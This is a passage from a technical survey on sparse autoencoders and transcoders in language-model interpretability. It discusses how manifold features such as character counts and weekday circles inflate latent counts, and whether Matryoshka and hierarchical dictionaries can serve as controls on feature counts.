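For a discrete feature, the first latent reduces the loss L from 1 to about λ, and further latents don't reduce it. The best dictionary therefore gives one latent to each of the N most common features, so the number of latents equals the number of features they represent. For a manifold, Michaud and colleagues assume that L(n) is proportional to n^(−β), so every additional latent reduces the loss a little. When β is small, the loss falls slowly and keeps falling over many latents. They also assume that feature frequencies follow a power law, with pᵢ proportional to i^(−(1+α)).

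One more latent for feature i then lowers the total loss by an amount proportional to pᵢnᵢ^(−(1+β)). In the best allocation this gain is the same for every feature, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. It follows that nᵢ is proportional to i^(−γ), with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β), and there are two regimes:

- If β is larger than α, γ is below 1. The number of discovered features, meaning those with at least one latent, grows in proportion to N.
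- If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1, and the sum of i^(−γ) over all features converges. The most common features then take a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary gets, and the number of discovered features grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7. Making the dictionary ten times as wide then yields only about five times as many features, so the number of latents per feature doubles.

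The count can also be too high in the favourable regime. If every feature is a manifold, the same approximations imply that the ratio of discovered features to latents tends to (β − α)/(1 + β). For α = 0.5 and β = 1, the limit is one feature for every four latents.

A single manifold can have a large effect if β is small enough. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and all the others discrete, with α = 0.5 and β well below α. A dictionary of 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold. The simulation calculates the best allocation under the model's assumptions without training an SAE, so it shows what the objective would reward if such a manifold existed.

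### Which regime real dictionaries are in

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. Their first guess for α comes from ranking latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they activate. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in one SAE and −0.57 in a wider one. They take this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 if latents match features one to one. But in the model, the exponent is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, which is in the favourable regime for any positive β. Latent frequencies are also a poor guide to feature frequencies, because absorption, composition and tiling all change how often latents activate. Their second guess, based on the rate at which language models improve with size, is an α between 0.07 and 0.34.

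For β, they trained SAEs on spheres of different dimensions. With six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a measured β of only about 0.05. This probably understates the β that matters, so the result is less worrying for real dictionaries than it looks. The measured β describes the total loss, which includes the unavoidable penalty for one active latent. At their penalty weight of 0.1, that floor is 0.0975 on a sphere of radius one, and extra latents can only reduce the loss above it. In the ideal calculation for a circle, the loss above the floor shrinks as 1/n², so β is 2. Similar reasoning for a sphere in eight dimensions gives a β of roughly 0.3. A simple curve is therefore unlikely to absorb millions of latents, but a surface with many dimensions might.

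The best evidence against runaway tiling comes from an experiment in which Michaud and colleagues varied the points' distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2. The loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, both for ReLU SAEs and for JumpReLU SAEs, which set activations below a learned threshold to zero.

A likely reason is that a latent needs a threshold to respond only to a narrow arc, and the right threshold depends on the radius. A threshold that limits a latent to 30 degrees on either side of its direction at radius 1 widens that range to 64 degrees at radius 2 and keeps the latent from activating at all at radius 0.5. Latents along fixed axes need no threshold and work at every radius.

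Real features do seem to vary in this way. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found circles for days and months in language models, and the reconstructions from the latents for these circles usually varied most in intensity, which sets the circle's radius. However, the argument about thresholds doesn't clearly apply to TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations. Doubling the radius doubles every dot product and leaves their order unchanged, so a TopK SAE could still use narrow arcs.

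Dense tiling should also leave many latents with nearly identical decoder directions. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in Gemma Scope SAEs. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined, each of those neighbours was dead. An SAE for the image model Inception-v1 had many more close pairs, although these could be duplicates. The Gemma result makes it unlikely that huge numbers of latents tile a few simple curves, but it doesn't rule out moderate tiling, because even ten latents spaced evenly around a circle have a nearest-neighbour similarity of only 0.81.

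### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. The classification depends on the manifold's embedding dimension k, the dimension of the flat subspace that contains it. For example, a circle has one coordinate, its angle, but its embedding dimension is 2.

- In capture, a fixed group of at most k latents reconstructs every point on the manifold.
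- In shattering, different latents are active on different regions, with almost no overlap.
- In dilution, the sets of active latents overlap a lot, but no group of k latents is enough.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible when k decoder directions span the manifold's subspace, the reconstruction error is low, and no two decoder directions in the dictionary are too similar (for k = 2, their cosine similarity must be below 1/3). Their proof replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised search for the best latents, so it doesn't guarantee that a trained SAE will capture anything. The definition of capture is also strict for SAEs. Because their activations can't be negative, two latents can't cover a circle centred on the origin, so even the compact four-latent solution wouldn't count as capture.

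To see when each outcome occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built a dataset from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, tori and helices, in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and varied the number active on each input from 3 to 25. With few active latents, manifolds shattered and unrelated manifolds shared latents. Capture occurred at intermediate numbers of active latents, and dilution at higher numbers.

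The best L0 is less clear. Bhalla and colleagues report that capture peaks at about 4 active latents, but the latents separated most cleanly into groups at 8 to 16. Four manifolds from this dataset together average about ten embedding dimensions, so the higher range fits the definition of capture better. Whichever L0 is best, the way the latents divided the manifolds changed with L0, which the experimenter chooses, even though the data and the width stayed the same.

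### Manifolds in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues then collected activations from layer 19 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B for variables such as temperature, age, colour, year and day of the week, using prompts like "They are 34 years old." They trained five types of SAE on the same layer's residual stream: ordinary L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch) and Matryoshka. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents.

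For each variable, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Averaged over variables and SAE types, the variance explained kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's embedding dimension, then levelled off. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds instead of capturing them.

Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activations of the ten latents most relevant to years against the year. Each latent responded smoothly over a limited range, and neighbouring ranges overlapped. But in most of the SAEs, some latents responded to the final digit, activating once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 doesn't cover a continuous stretch of the timeline and may well correspond to a separate feature, since the final digit is useful for arithmetic and spelling.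 Some of the latents in excess of a manifold's embedding dimension could therefore represent other information in the same activations.

Comparing SAEs gives more direct evidence of an artifact. Decoder directions matched only weakly across different types of SAE, but on inputs from a single manifold, the latents' activations matched strongly. So the SAEs represent the same manifold shape but divide it among their latents differently.

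### Grouping the latents of one manifold

Correcting a count for tiling requires knowing which latents belong to the same manifold. Engels and colleagues grouped latents whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity. They reasoned that a sparsity penalty discourages using two latents at once for a two-dimensional feature, so an SAE will learn many similar latents that cover it. This grouping should work for a densely tiled curve, where each latent resembles its neighbours. It can fail under capture, where the latents may be perpendicular, or when only a few widely spaced latents cover the curve.

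Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they activate. They record whether each latent is on or off and fit an Ising model to this data. The model estimates a coupling for each pair of latents, accounting for how often each latent activates and for all the other pairs. Couplings are positive between latents that capture a manifold together, negative between latents that shatter it, and mixed under dilution. Shattering gives negative couplings because when the latent for one arc is on, the latents for the other arcs are off. A group with strong couplings of either sign is therefore a candidate manifold.

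One very small test compared methods for grouping latents, using nine latents chosen in advance, three each for colours, days and temperatures. Ising couplings and a simpler measure of co-activation separated the three groups most clearly, while decoder similarity did not recover them. On a whole BatchTopK SAE, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias and, unexpectedly, one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

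Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery unreliable because many latents respond to more than one manifold. Negative couplings may also occur between latents for separate features. For example, latents for French and German text would rarely activate together, and grouping them as pieces of one manifold would make the feature count too low. The method is useful for suggesting manifolds to investigate, but it is not yet reliable enough to count the features a dictionary represents.

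### A curve that the model rotates

Merging tiled latents is justified only if the network treats the manifold as one variable. The most detailed evidence that a network does this comes from a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model tracks the number of characters since the last line break, although it receives only tokens.

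In a dictionary with 10 million latents, Gurnee and colleagues found ten that respond to the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between 45 and 65, and the ranges get wider at higher counts. Usually two or three are active at once. They also computed the model's average activation for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 vectors lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variance. The ten latents reconstruct the curve closely, but the dictionary introduces slight kinks near the decoder directions, where the model's own curve is smooth.

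Interventions confirm that the model uses this six-dimensional subspace. Removing it made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In another test, the text had reached 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit on the line. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the one for a different count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line.

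The way the model uses the count is even better evidence for a single curve. A separate curve represents the line width. Some attention heads multiply the two curves by weight matrices that rotate one relative to the other, so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. A large dot product then means the end of the line is near. One rotation works for every width, which would be hard to explain if the model had ten unrelated features with their own connections. Several heads use different offsets, and together they determine the number of remaining characters more precisely than any one head could.

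This also explains why the model doesn't store the count only along one direction. Such a direction exists, since a linear probe can predict the count with an R² of 0.985. But the dot product of two one-dimensional representations multiplies the two numbers, and their product doesn't peak when they are close. A curve in several dimensions lets the model compare two counts by rotation.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the ten latents and the curve as two views of the same representation, and don't regard the latents as mistakes. The latents helped them find the curve, but they say that describing the model through latents imposes a "complexity tax" by breaking it into many small parts.

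Ten latents stand for one variable in this example, so counting latents would overstate the number of variables. But the same family appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, with some further splitting by line width, so the number of latents in it did not keep growing with the dictionary. The latents also don't show superposed computation in an MLP, because attention heads appear to do most of the counting. Eleven heads in the first two layers are enough to predict the count with an R² of 0.97.

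### Circles of days and months

Engels and colleagues found the best-known manifolds in language models, which are circular features. They define a feature as irreducibly multi-dimensional if no rotation or shift separates it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. They clustered the latents of SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and scored 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by approximate versions of this definition. The cluster for days of the week ranked 9th, the one for years of the twentieth century ranked 15th, and the one for months ranked 28th. They found few other interpretable examples and don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

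"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" tested whether models use their circles for days and months by asking questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would achieve, even though it has both circles too. A circle in a model's activations therefore does not show that the model can compute with it.

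In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues replaced the position on the circle with the position for another day or month, and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. In Mistral, they also tried positions off the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. So these models use the plane that contains the circle, at least for this task.

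The days' circular arrangement doesn't show that the points between them mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which they took as some support for a continuous circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B but found that it was small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts.

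Gupta and colleagues also asked the model to predict the hour in sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway along the circle towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02. Moving it equally far along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but not as a position between days along the circle.

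When they moved the activation steadily around the circle at layer 2, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly in between. The same movement at layer 28 had a smoother effect. Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations along their manifolds at layer 19 of the same model and saw the output change gradually. But a smooth response to an intervention late in the model doesn't establish that the representation is continuous in earlier layers.

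If Gupta and colleagues are right, seven latents for the seven days would be the correct description of seven states that happen to lie in a circle, not an artifact of tiling. The study doesn't settle the matter for other manifolds, because days of the week are already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous variables such as colour to future work. They also note that the individual steps in their sensitivity measurements partly reflect the fact that there are seven weekday tokens.

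### How correlations can produce a circle

A circle can appear even when a model never represents a cyclic variable. In Prieto and colleagues' word-list experiments, each month is a separate one-dimensional feature, equal to 1 if its name occurs in the passage and 0 otherwise. January occurs with February and December more often than with August, so the correlations between the twelve features form a cycle. A principal component analysis of the raw word lists, before any training, arranges the months in a circle.

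A network that compresses 10,000 such features into 1,000 dimensions learns the same arrangement. The overlap between related words is again useful. For example, "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas". The months overlap with one another, yet a linear decoder recovers all twelve with an average R² of 0.98. Two dimensions can't hold twelve independent linear readouts, so the months must extend beyond the plane of the circle, which is only their projection onto the two directions with the most variance.

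The arrangement also depends on how tightly the network compresses the features. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each feature had its own dimension.

On this account, an SAE with twelve month latents has found twelve real features in superposition, and merging them into one circular variable would undercount them. Engels and colleagues instead hold that the twelve latents cover one two-dimensional feature. Their intervention doesn't clearly decide between the two accounts, because twelve separate features with directions arranged in a circle would also respond when someone moves the activation from one month to another.

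Prieto and colleagues propose looking at the correlations in the data. They call the month features presence-coding, because each one only signals whether something is present. A value-coding feature represents a number that a linear readout can recover, such as a coordinate, and its geometry doesn't depend on correlations. One of their networks was trained to predict the direction from one US city to another. No pair of cities occurred more than once, so correlations gave the network no reason to place neighbouring cities together, but it still learned a map. Accuracy was 98% for the intact network, 93% when only the two directions encoding the coordinates were kept, and 22% when only those two were removed.

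This test works when the experimenter controls the data. In ordinary text, related values nearly always occur together, and a model may also need to compute with them, so both explanations can apply to the same circle. The character count is clearer evidence of a true manifold, because the rotation in the attention heads works only if the model represents the counts in the right order and at the right distances.

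### Manifolds can overlap too

Counting each manifold as one feature, instead of counting the latents that tile it, gives fewer features but doesn't remove superposition. Engels and colleagues restate the superposition hypothesis for multidimensional features. An activation is still a sum of a few features out of many, but each feature occupies a small subspace instead of a single direction, and any two of these subspaces are nearly perpendicular. According to Bhalla and colleagues, superposition arises when the manifolds' embedding dimensions add up to more than the layer's dimension.

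For example, suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions stores 1,000 manifolds like the one for character counts, each with an embedding dimension of 6 and covered by ten latents. Together the manifolds need 6,000 dimensions, more than the layer has, so they have to overlap. Counting the 10,000 latents a dictionary would find overstates the dimensions needed, and counting only the 1,000 variables makes it look as if there is plenty of room. As with one-dimensional features, the overlap is useful only if few manifolds are active at once and the network can still read each of them. The synthetic dataset of Bhalla and colleagues doesn't quite test this situation, because the embedding dimensions of its 48 manifolds add up to about 126, just below the 128 available.

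The embedding dimension is also a better basis for claims about computation than the number of latents or the number of variables. If an MLP received a character count as a plain number and produced a curve in six dimensions, it would need at least six neurons to do so without superposition, because the outputs of fewer neurons can't vary in six independent directions. Counting ten latents as ten functions would overstate the computation, since the dictionary can divide the same curve into more or fewer arcs, while counting one function for the one variable would leave out the computation needed to bend the curve.

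Bricken and colleagues found 3,636 latents for 512 neurons, and whether we count variables or dimensions matters a great deal here. If every latent belonged to a manifold with ten latents and six dimensions, there would be only about 364 variables, fewer than one per neuron. But these variables would have about 2,180 dimensions in total, more than four per neuron. Tiling could explain the whole surplus only if the average manifold had more than seven latents per embedding dimension, compared with fewer than two in the character-counting example.

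## Matryoshka and hierarchical dictionaries as a control on the count

Splitting, absorption and composition all lower the usual training loss for dictionaries. One check is to change that loss, train a second dictionary on the same activations, and see which latents reappear. The surplus of latents over neurons should shrink if it comes from the loss and mostly remain if it comes from the network. The best-tested candidate for the second dictionary is the Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues. They designed it to produce more useful latents, and using it as a control on a count raises further problems.

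### Reconstructing the input from every prefix

A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and picks several widths m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the last being the full width. The first m latents form a prefix. The encoder computes each activation once, as usual, but the decoder makes a separate reconstruction x̂ₘ from each prefix. Training minimises the sum of the errors

‖x − x̂ₘ₁‖² + ‖x − x̂ₘ₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₘₙ‖²

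along with the usual sparsity constraint. A flat SAE, meaning one without nested prefixes, has only the last term.

The earlier example of absorption shows what the other terms do. On inputs with both parent and child (w₁ + w₂), the parent's latent activates at 1 − δ and the child's latent supplies the missing δw₁. Suppose the first prefix contains the parent's latent but not the child's. The losses on these inputs are:

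| δ | L1 | Error of the full dictionary | Error of the first prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A flat SAE's loss doesn't include the last column, so it keeps falling as δ rises to 1, where the parent's latent is inactive. In the nested SAE, the first prefix has an error of 1 + δ². The 1 is unavoidable because the prefix has no latent for the child, but the δ² comes from the gap in the parent's latent. At penalty weight λ, the total loss is 1 + δ² + λ(2 − δ), which is lowest at δ = λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the parent's latent still activates on these inputs, but a fifth less strongly.

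Nesting therefore penalizes gaps without ruling them out, and the penalty depends on where the two latents are in the order. With five prefixes, if the parent is in the first group and the child is in the last, four of the reconstructions include the parent without the child, and the penalty is 4δ². If both latents are in the same group, no prefix separates them, and the loss favors absorption as much as it does in a flat SAE. In the main dictionary of Bussmann and colleagues, the last group contains 34,816 of the 65,536 latents, so over half of the dictionary has no protection against absorption within the group.

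A similar condition applies to composition. In the earlier example with 10 colours and 10 shapes, a first prefix of 20 latents can reconstruct every input from single colours and shapes, whereas 20 pair latents would cover only a fifth of the combinations. Because "red" and "triangle" must both be active for the prefix to reconstruct a red triangle, a later "red triangle" latent has nothing left to reconstruct. But a first prefix of 100 latents has room for every pair, so the usual incentive to compose returns.

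Nesting can add latents where a flat SAE would split a feature. If a feature has two subtypes, a flat SAE may learn one latent for each, while a nested SAE may learn a general latent in its first prefix and a correction for each subtype later, for a total of three. Nesting keeps the general latent but doesn't reduce the count, and the experimenter still chooses the width. A nested dictionary can therefore serve as a control only through some measure other than its number of latents.

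### Three tests of the Matryoshka SAE

Bussmann and colleagues generated data from a tree of 20 binary features in 20 dimensions, where each feature could occur only if its parent did. They trained a flat SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on this data, with 20 latents each. In the flat SAE, the parents' latents stopped activating when a child was present. In the Matryoshka SAE they stayed active, and the decoder directions closely matched the true features. Both SAEs were given the correct number of latents, so the experiment tests whether nesting recovers the right features, not whether it corrects a wrong count.

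They then trained SAEs on a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. In a flat SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words in general, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a flat SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a general latent without these gaps and latents for the individual names. This is the desired behaviour, but it is a single example chosen for illustration.

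The main test used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents and prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 on 500 million tokens. They compared them with six flat designs from SAEBench, trained on the same data in the same order. The closest comparison is with BatchTopK, because the Matryoshka SAEs select their active latents by the same rule. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

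| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The reduction in absorption is very large for a loss of two percentage points in variance explained. At higher L0, replacing the real activations with Matryoshka reconstructions harmed the model's predictions about as little as using BatchTopK reconstructions. On 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a profession or a programming language, classifiers built from a single Matryoshka latent beat those built from a single BatchTopK latent at every L0. Removing the Matryoshka latents for one class also affected classifiers for other classes less than removing BatchTopK latents did. The two kinds of latent were about equally interpretable in an automated test.

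Training took about 50% longer with five prefixes. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which describes a similar nested SAE, reports an increase of about 25% per training step.

The drop from three latents per letter to one comes closest to correcting the count. If every feature in the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had been split three ways, merging the pieces would reduce 3,636 latents to 1,212, still more than twice the 512 neurons. This is only a rough illustration, since that dictionary comes from a different model and kind of layer. The drop also doesn't mean that the Gemma dictionary contains fewer latents overall. It has 65,536, the same as its flat counterpart, and the latents no longer needed for letters do something else.

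Nesting gave no advantage in a model trained on chess games, the one trained network where Bussmann and colleagues could compare latents with a list of known features, such as which piece is on which square. Matryoshka SAEs matched these features and reconstructed the board about as well as other designs at low L0, and slightly worse above an L0 of 150. The researchers suggest that 150 active latents may be too many for a model with only 512 dimensions. Perhaps the features of a chessboard are not hierarchical enough for nesting to help.

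### How rarely the later latents activate

In a separate experiment, Bussmann and colleagues split a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents into its prefixes and trained a flat SAE to match each prefix in width and L0. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

| Prefix width | Average L0 of the prefix | Latents added | Average share of tokens on which an added latent is active |
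|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 22 | 2,304 | 0.95% |
| 4,608 | 25 | 2,304 | 0.13% |
| 9,216 | 27 | 4,608 | 0.04% |
| 18,432 | 29 | 9,216 | 0.02% |
| 36,864 | 32 | 18,432 | 0.02% |

Of the 32 latents active on an average token, 22 come from the first 6% of the dictionary and only three from the second half. The rare latents in the second half may well be real features. But they dominate a count of latents while contributing little to the description of any one activation, so the count depends mostly on the latents with the least evidence.

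Bussmann and colleagues also trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions, as Leask and colleagues had done. For the largest dictionaries, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the flat SAE's directions and 42% in the Matryoshka SAE's. This percentage rose with width for flat SAEs but stayed roughly constant for Matryoshka prefixes. The difference suggests that some of the structure shared between flat latents comes from the training objective. Most of the shared structure remains after nesting, so nesting may remove only part of the artifact, or real features may share components too.

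### Hedging in the early prefixes

A short prefix is a narrow dictionary, so its latents can hedge. In the earlier example, where the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%, a single latent tilts about 17 degrees towards the child. A flat dictionary with two latents can reconstruct every input exactly without tilting either of them.

A nested dictionary with the same two latents is in between. If the parent's latent is tilted by an angle θ and the child's latent corrects the remaining error on joint inputs, the total error of the two reconstructions is

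0.3 × 2sin²θ + 0.1 × (1 − sin 2θ)

ignoring sparsity. This is lowest at about 9 degrees. If there are five prefixes and the child's latent appears only in the last, the best angle is about 14 degrees, close to the value for a dictionary that has no latent for the child at all. So a latent in an early prefix can contain part of a feature that has its own latent later. More prefixes between parent and child make absorption more costly, but they also strengthen hedging.

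The absorption rate wouldn't detect hedging, because a hedged latent is active, usually too strongly, where an absorbed one is inactive. Hedging replacing absorption could therefore account for part of the fall from 0.49 to 0.05, and Bussmann and colleagues did not measure hedging.

When they weakened the nesting by giving the smaller prefixes less weight in the loss, reconstruction preserved the language model's predictions better, but absorption got worse. Using three groups of latents instead of five had similar effects, while using ten reduced absorption slightly but made reconstruction and interpretability much worse. No setting is neutral, so anyone who uses a nested dictionary as a control should report results for several choices of prefix.

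### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

The Matryoshka SAE changes only the loss. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) changes the structure of the dictionary. Each top-level latent has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 sublatents, which runs only when the top-level latent is active and activates at most one sublatent. A top-level latent for marriage, for example, had sublatents for divorce and engagement. The reconstruction of a corgi would be the "dog" direction plus a correction for "corgi, given that it is a dog". A sublatent can't replace its parent, because it activates only when the parent is active. Muchane and colleagues also penalise the error of the top level on its own, with a weight of 0.1, much as a Matryoshka SAE penalises the error of each prefix.

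They trained these dictionaries on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. The dictionaries reconstructed activations better than flat SAEs with the same number of top-level latents, as expected from the extra sublatents. More usefully, they showed less first-letter absorption, and it rose more slowly with width.

Muchane and colleagues also looked for duplicate latents that do the same job in different languages, which they regard as redundant because models share many features between languages. They translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight most active latents at the end of each version. English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 of the eight in the hierarchical SAE and 3.1 in a flat SAE. French and Spanish versions shared 5.1 and 4.4, respectively. The improvement is modest, and some of the language-specific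 detail may have moved into the sublatents.

A hierarchical dictionary also makes it less clear what to count. With 16,384 top-level latents and 16 sublatents under each, the total is about 16,000 without the sublatents or about 279,000 with them. The 16 sublatents of one parent write to only a four-dimensional subspace, so the same part of the dictionary could count as one category, four dimensions or 16 values. The manifolds in the previous section raised the same problem.

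Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, instead changed how the encoder selects latents. Their encoder uses matching pursuit, an older signal-processing algorithm:

1. Start with the whole activation vector as the residual, the part still to be explained.
2. Find the decoder direction with the largest dot product with the residual.
3. Subtract the residual's component along that direction.
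4. Repeat with what remains, up to a fixed number of steps.

After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just used. This suits hierarchies where a parent's direction is perpendicular to its children's but the children's directions overlap with one another. Costa and colleagues cite evidence from language models for this arrangement. They report that on synthetic trees, existing SAEs, including ones with hierarchical training objectives, don't capture this structure faithfully, while their own SAE preserves it within and between levels. Bussmann and colleagues, however, got a clean result on their own tree, likely because its 20 features had 20 dimensions available and so did not have to overlap.

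Matching pursuit doesn't remove the incentive for absorption, because a tight limit on the number of steps has the same effect as a low L0. Its encoder is also more powerful than an ordinary one because each choice depends on the previous ones, so it can find latents that no single weighted sum and threshold could detect. Costa and colleagues consider this an advantage for finding features, but it makes the latents weaker evidence of what the network computes, because more of the nonlinear computation happens in the dictionary.

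### Latents that survive retraining

If the early latents of a Matryoshka SAE are features of the network, they should stay useful when the rest of the dictionary changes. Martin-Linares and Ling tested something close to this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents and scored each latent in the smallest prefix by its activation multiplied by the sensitivity of the model's next-token loss to that latent's direction. They kept the smallest set of latents that made up 90% of the total score, called the "core", froze its encoder directions, reset everything else and trained again. After seven rounds, 197 latents belonged to both of the last two cores.

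A control experiment suggests that these core directions are useful. When Martin-Linares and Ling instead froze 197 random encoder directions, the SAEs gradually stopped using them during training, whereas the core directions stayed active. SAEs built around the core also had less feature absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs.

But 197 is not an estimate of the number of features, because only latents in the smallest prefix could enter the core and the 90% threshold was a choice. The procedure also copied the encoder directions from one round to the next, so the latents' survival shows that they remained useful when available, not that training would find them again. Survival also depended heavily on L0. Few latents carried over between rounds at an L0 of 20 to 80, many did at 160 and 320, and training could collapse at 640. A test of whether latents persist could therefore give opposite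 results at two common settings of L0.

### Nested transcoders

A control on claims about an MLP's computation would need nested transcoders instead of SAEs. In *How does My Model Fail?*, Tang, Sinha and Liu (2025) trained some on a small image classifier that detects physically impossible content, such as distorted hands. The classifier's hidden layer has 256 neurons and takes 768 numbers from a pretrained vision model. The transcoders had up to 2,048 latents, or eight per neuron.

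Tang and colleagues wanted to find kinds of image error. Their main measure was the share of latents for which at least 95% of the activating images contained an error, which was 16.0% for the nested transcoder and 12.7% for a flat one. Comparing nested and flat transcoders is the right kind of control, but the share could be higher either because the nested transcoder found more kinds of error or because it divided one kind among more latents. For example, splitting an "impossible hands" latent into five would raise the share. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the surplus of eight latents per neuron comes from the classifier or the transcoder.

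Nested dictionaries now exist for much larger models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. For four layers of each model, the transcoders come in widths of about 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000, with extra random seeds for one setting. Some also have a direct linear path from input to output, so they don't need latents for the linear part of what the MLP does. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, training used a version of the Matryoshka loss because of its record of reducing absorption.

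Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page says that Matryoshka training helps the SAEs find more useful concepts and resolves flaws. McDougall and colleagues are more cautious. They list as open problems whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting and whether SAEs combine independent features in language models as they do in toy models. Researchers could use the release to compare nested transcoders across widths. To compare them with flat ones, someone would have to train matching dictionaries without the nested loss.

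### A comparison of flat and nested dictionaries

The fairest comparison would train pairs of transcoders on the same MLP, one with nesting and one without. The two should have the same width, L0, training tokens and optimiser settings, and the comparison should be repeated at several widths and with at least two random seeds. Two measurements would be more informative than the total number of latents.

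One is the number of latents needed for a fixed level of performance. A researcher could replace the MLP with the transcoder, rank the latents by their effect on the model's output, and keep only the top K, raising K until the model reaches a target score. The ranking method has to be the same for both transcoders, and the target has to be low enough for the nested one to reach despite its larger reconstruction error. A task that plausibly needs many separate functions, such as completing facts about thousands of different people, would be a better target than overall prediction loss. Prediction loss is a poor target because a small MLP can recover much of it.

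The other measurement is how many latents persist across widths. For each latent in a narrow dictionary, the researcher would look for one in a wider dictionary that activates on the same tokens and has a similar decoder direction. Direction alone isn't enough, because a latent can keep its direction but stop activating on "Lily" and "Sue". The wider dictionary must also come from a separate training run, since the prefixes of a single Matryoshka SAE share their latents by construction. Two runs at the same width would show how many matches to expect when only the random seed changes.

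Suppose, purely for illustration, that the MLP has 10,000 neurons and that a flat transcoder needs 60,000 latents to reach the target, with the number rising as it gets wider. The nested transcoder might then give these results:

| Latents needed by the nested transcoder | Effect of more width | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Number stays stable and latents persist | Most of the surplus probably comes from the flat objective |
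| 50,000 | Number stays stable and latents persist | Artifacts that nesting suppresses explain little of the surplus |
| 50,000 | Number keeps rising and latents change | The surplus could be rare features or artifacts that nesting does not suppress |

The first result would strongly support the artifact explanation of this count. It wouldn't show that the MLP computes without superposition, because the nested transcoder might merge several functions into one latent, and even 8,000 functions could be spread over shared neurons. The second result would count against splitting, absorption and composition as explanations. To support computation in superposition, we would also need evidence that the MLP produces these functions itself and that later layers use them.

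None of the studies described here made this comparison or used a nested dictionary to test for computation in superposition. The closest figures, the one and three latents per first letter, cover a single family of features in the residual stream and have no neuron count for comparison.

### Artifacts of the nested objective

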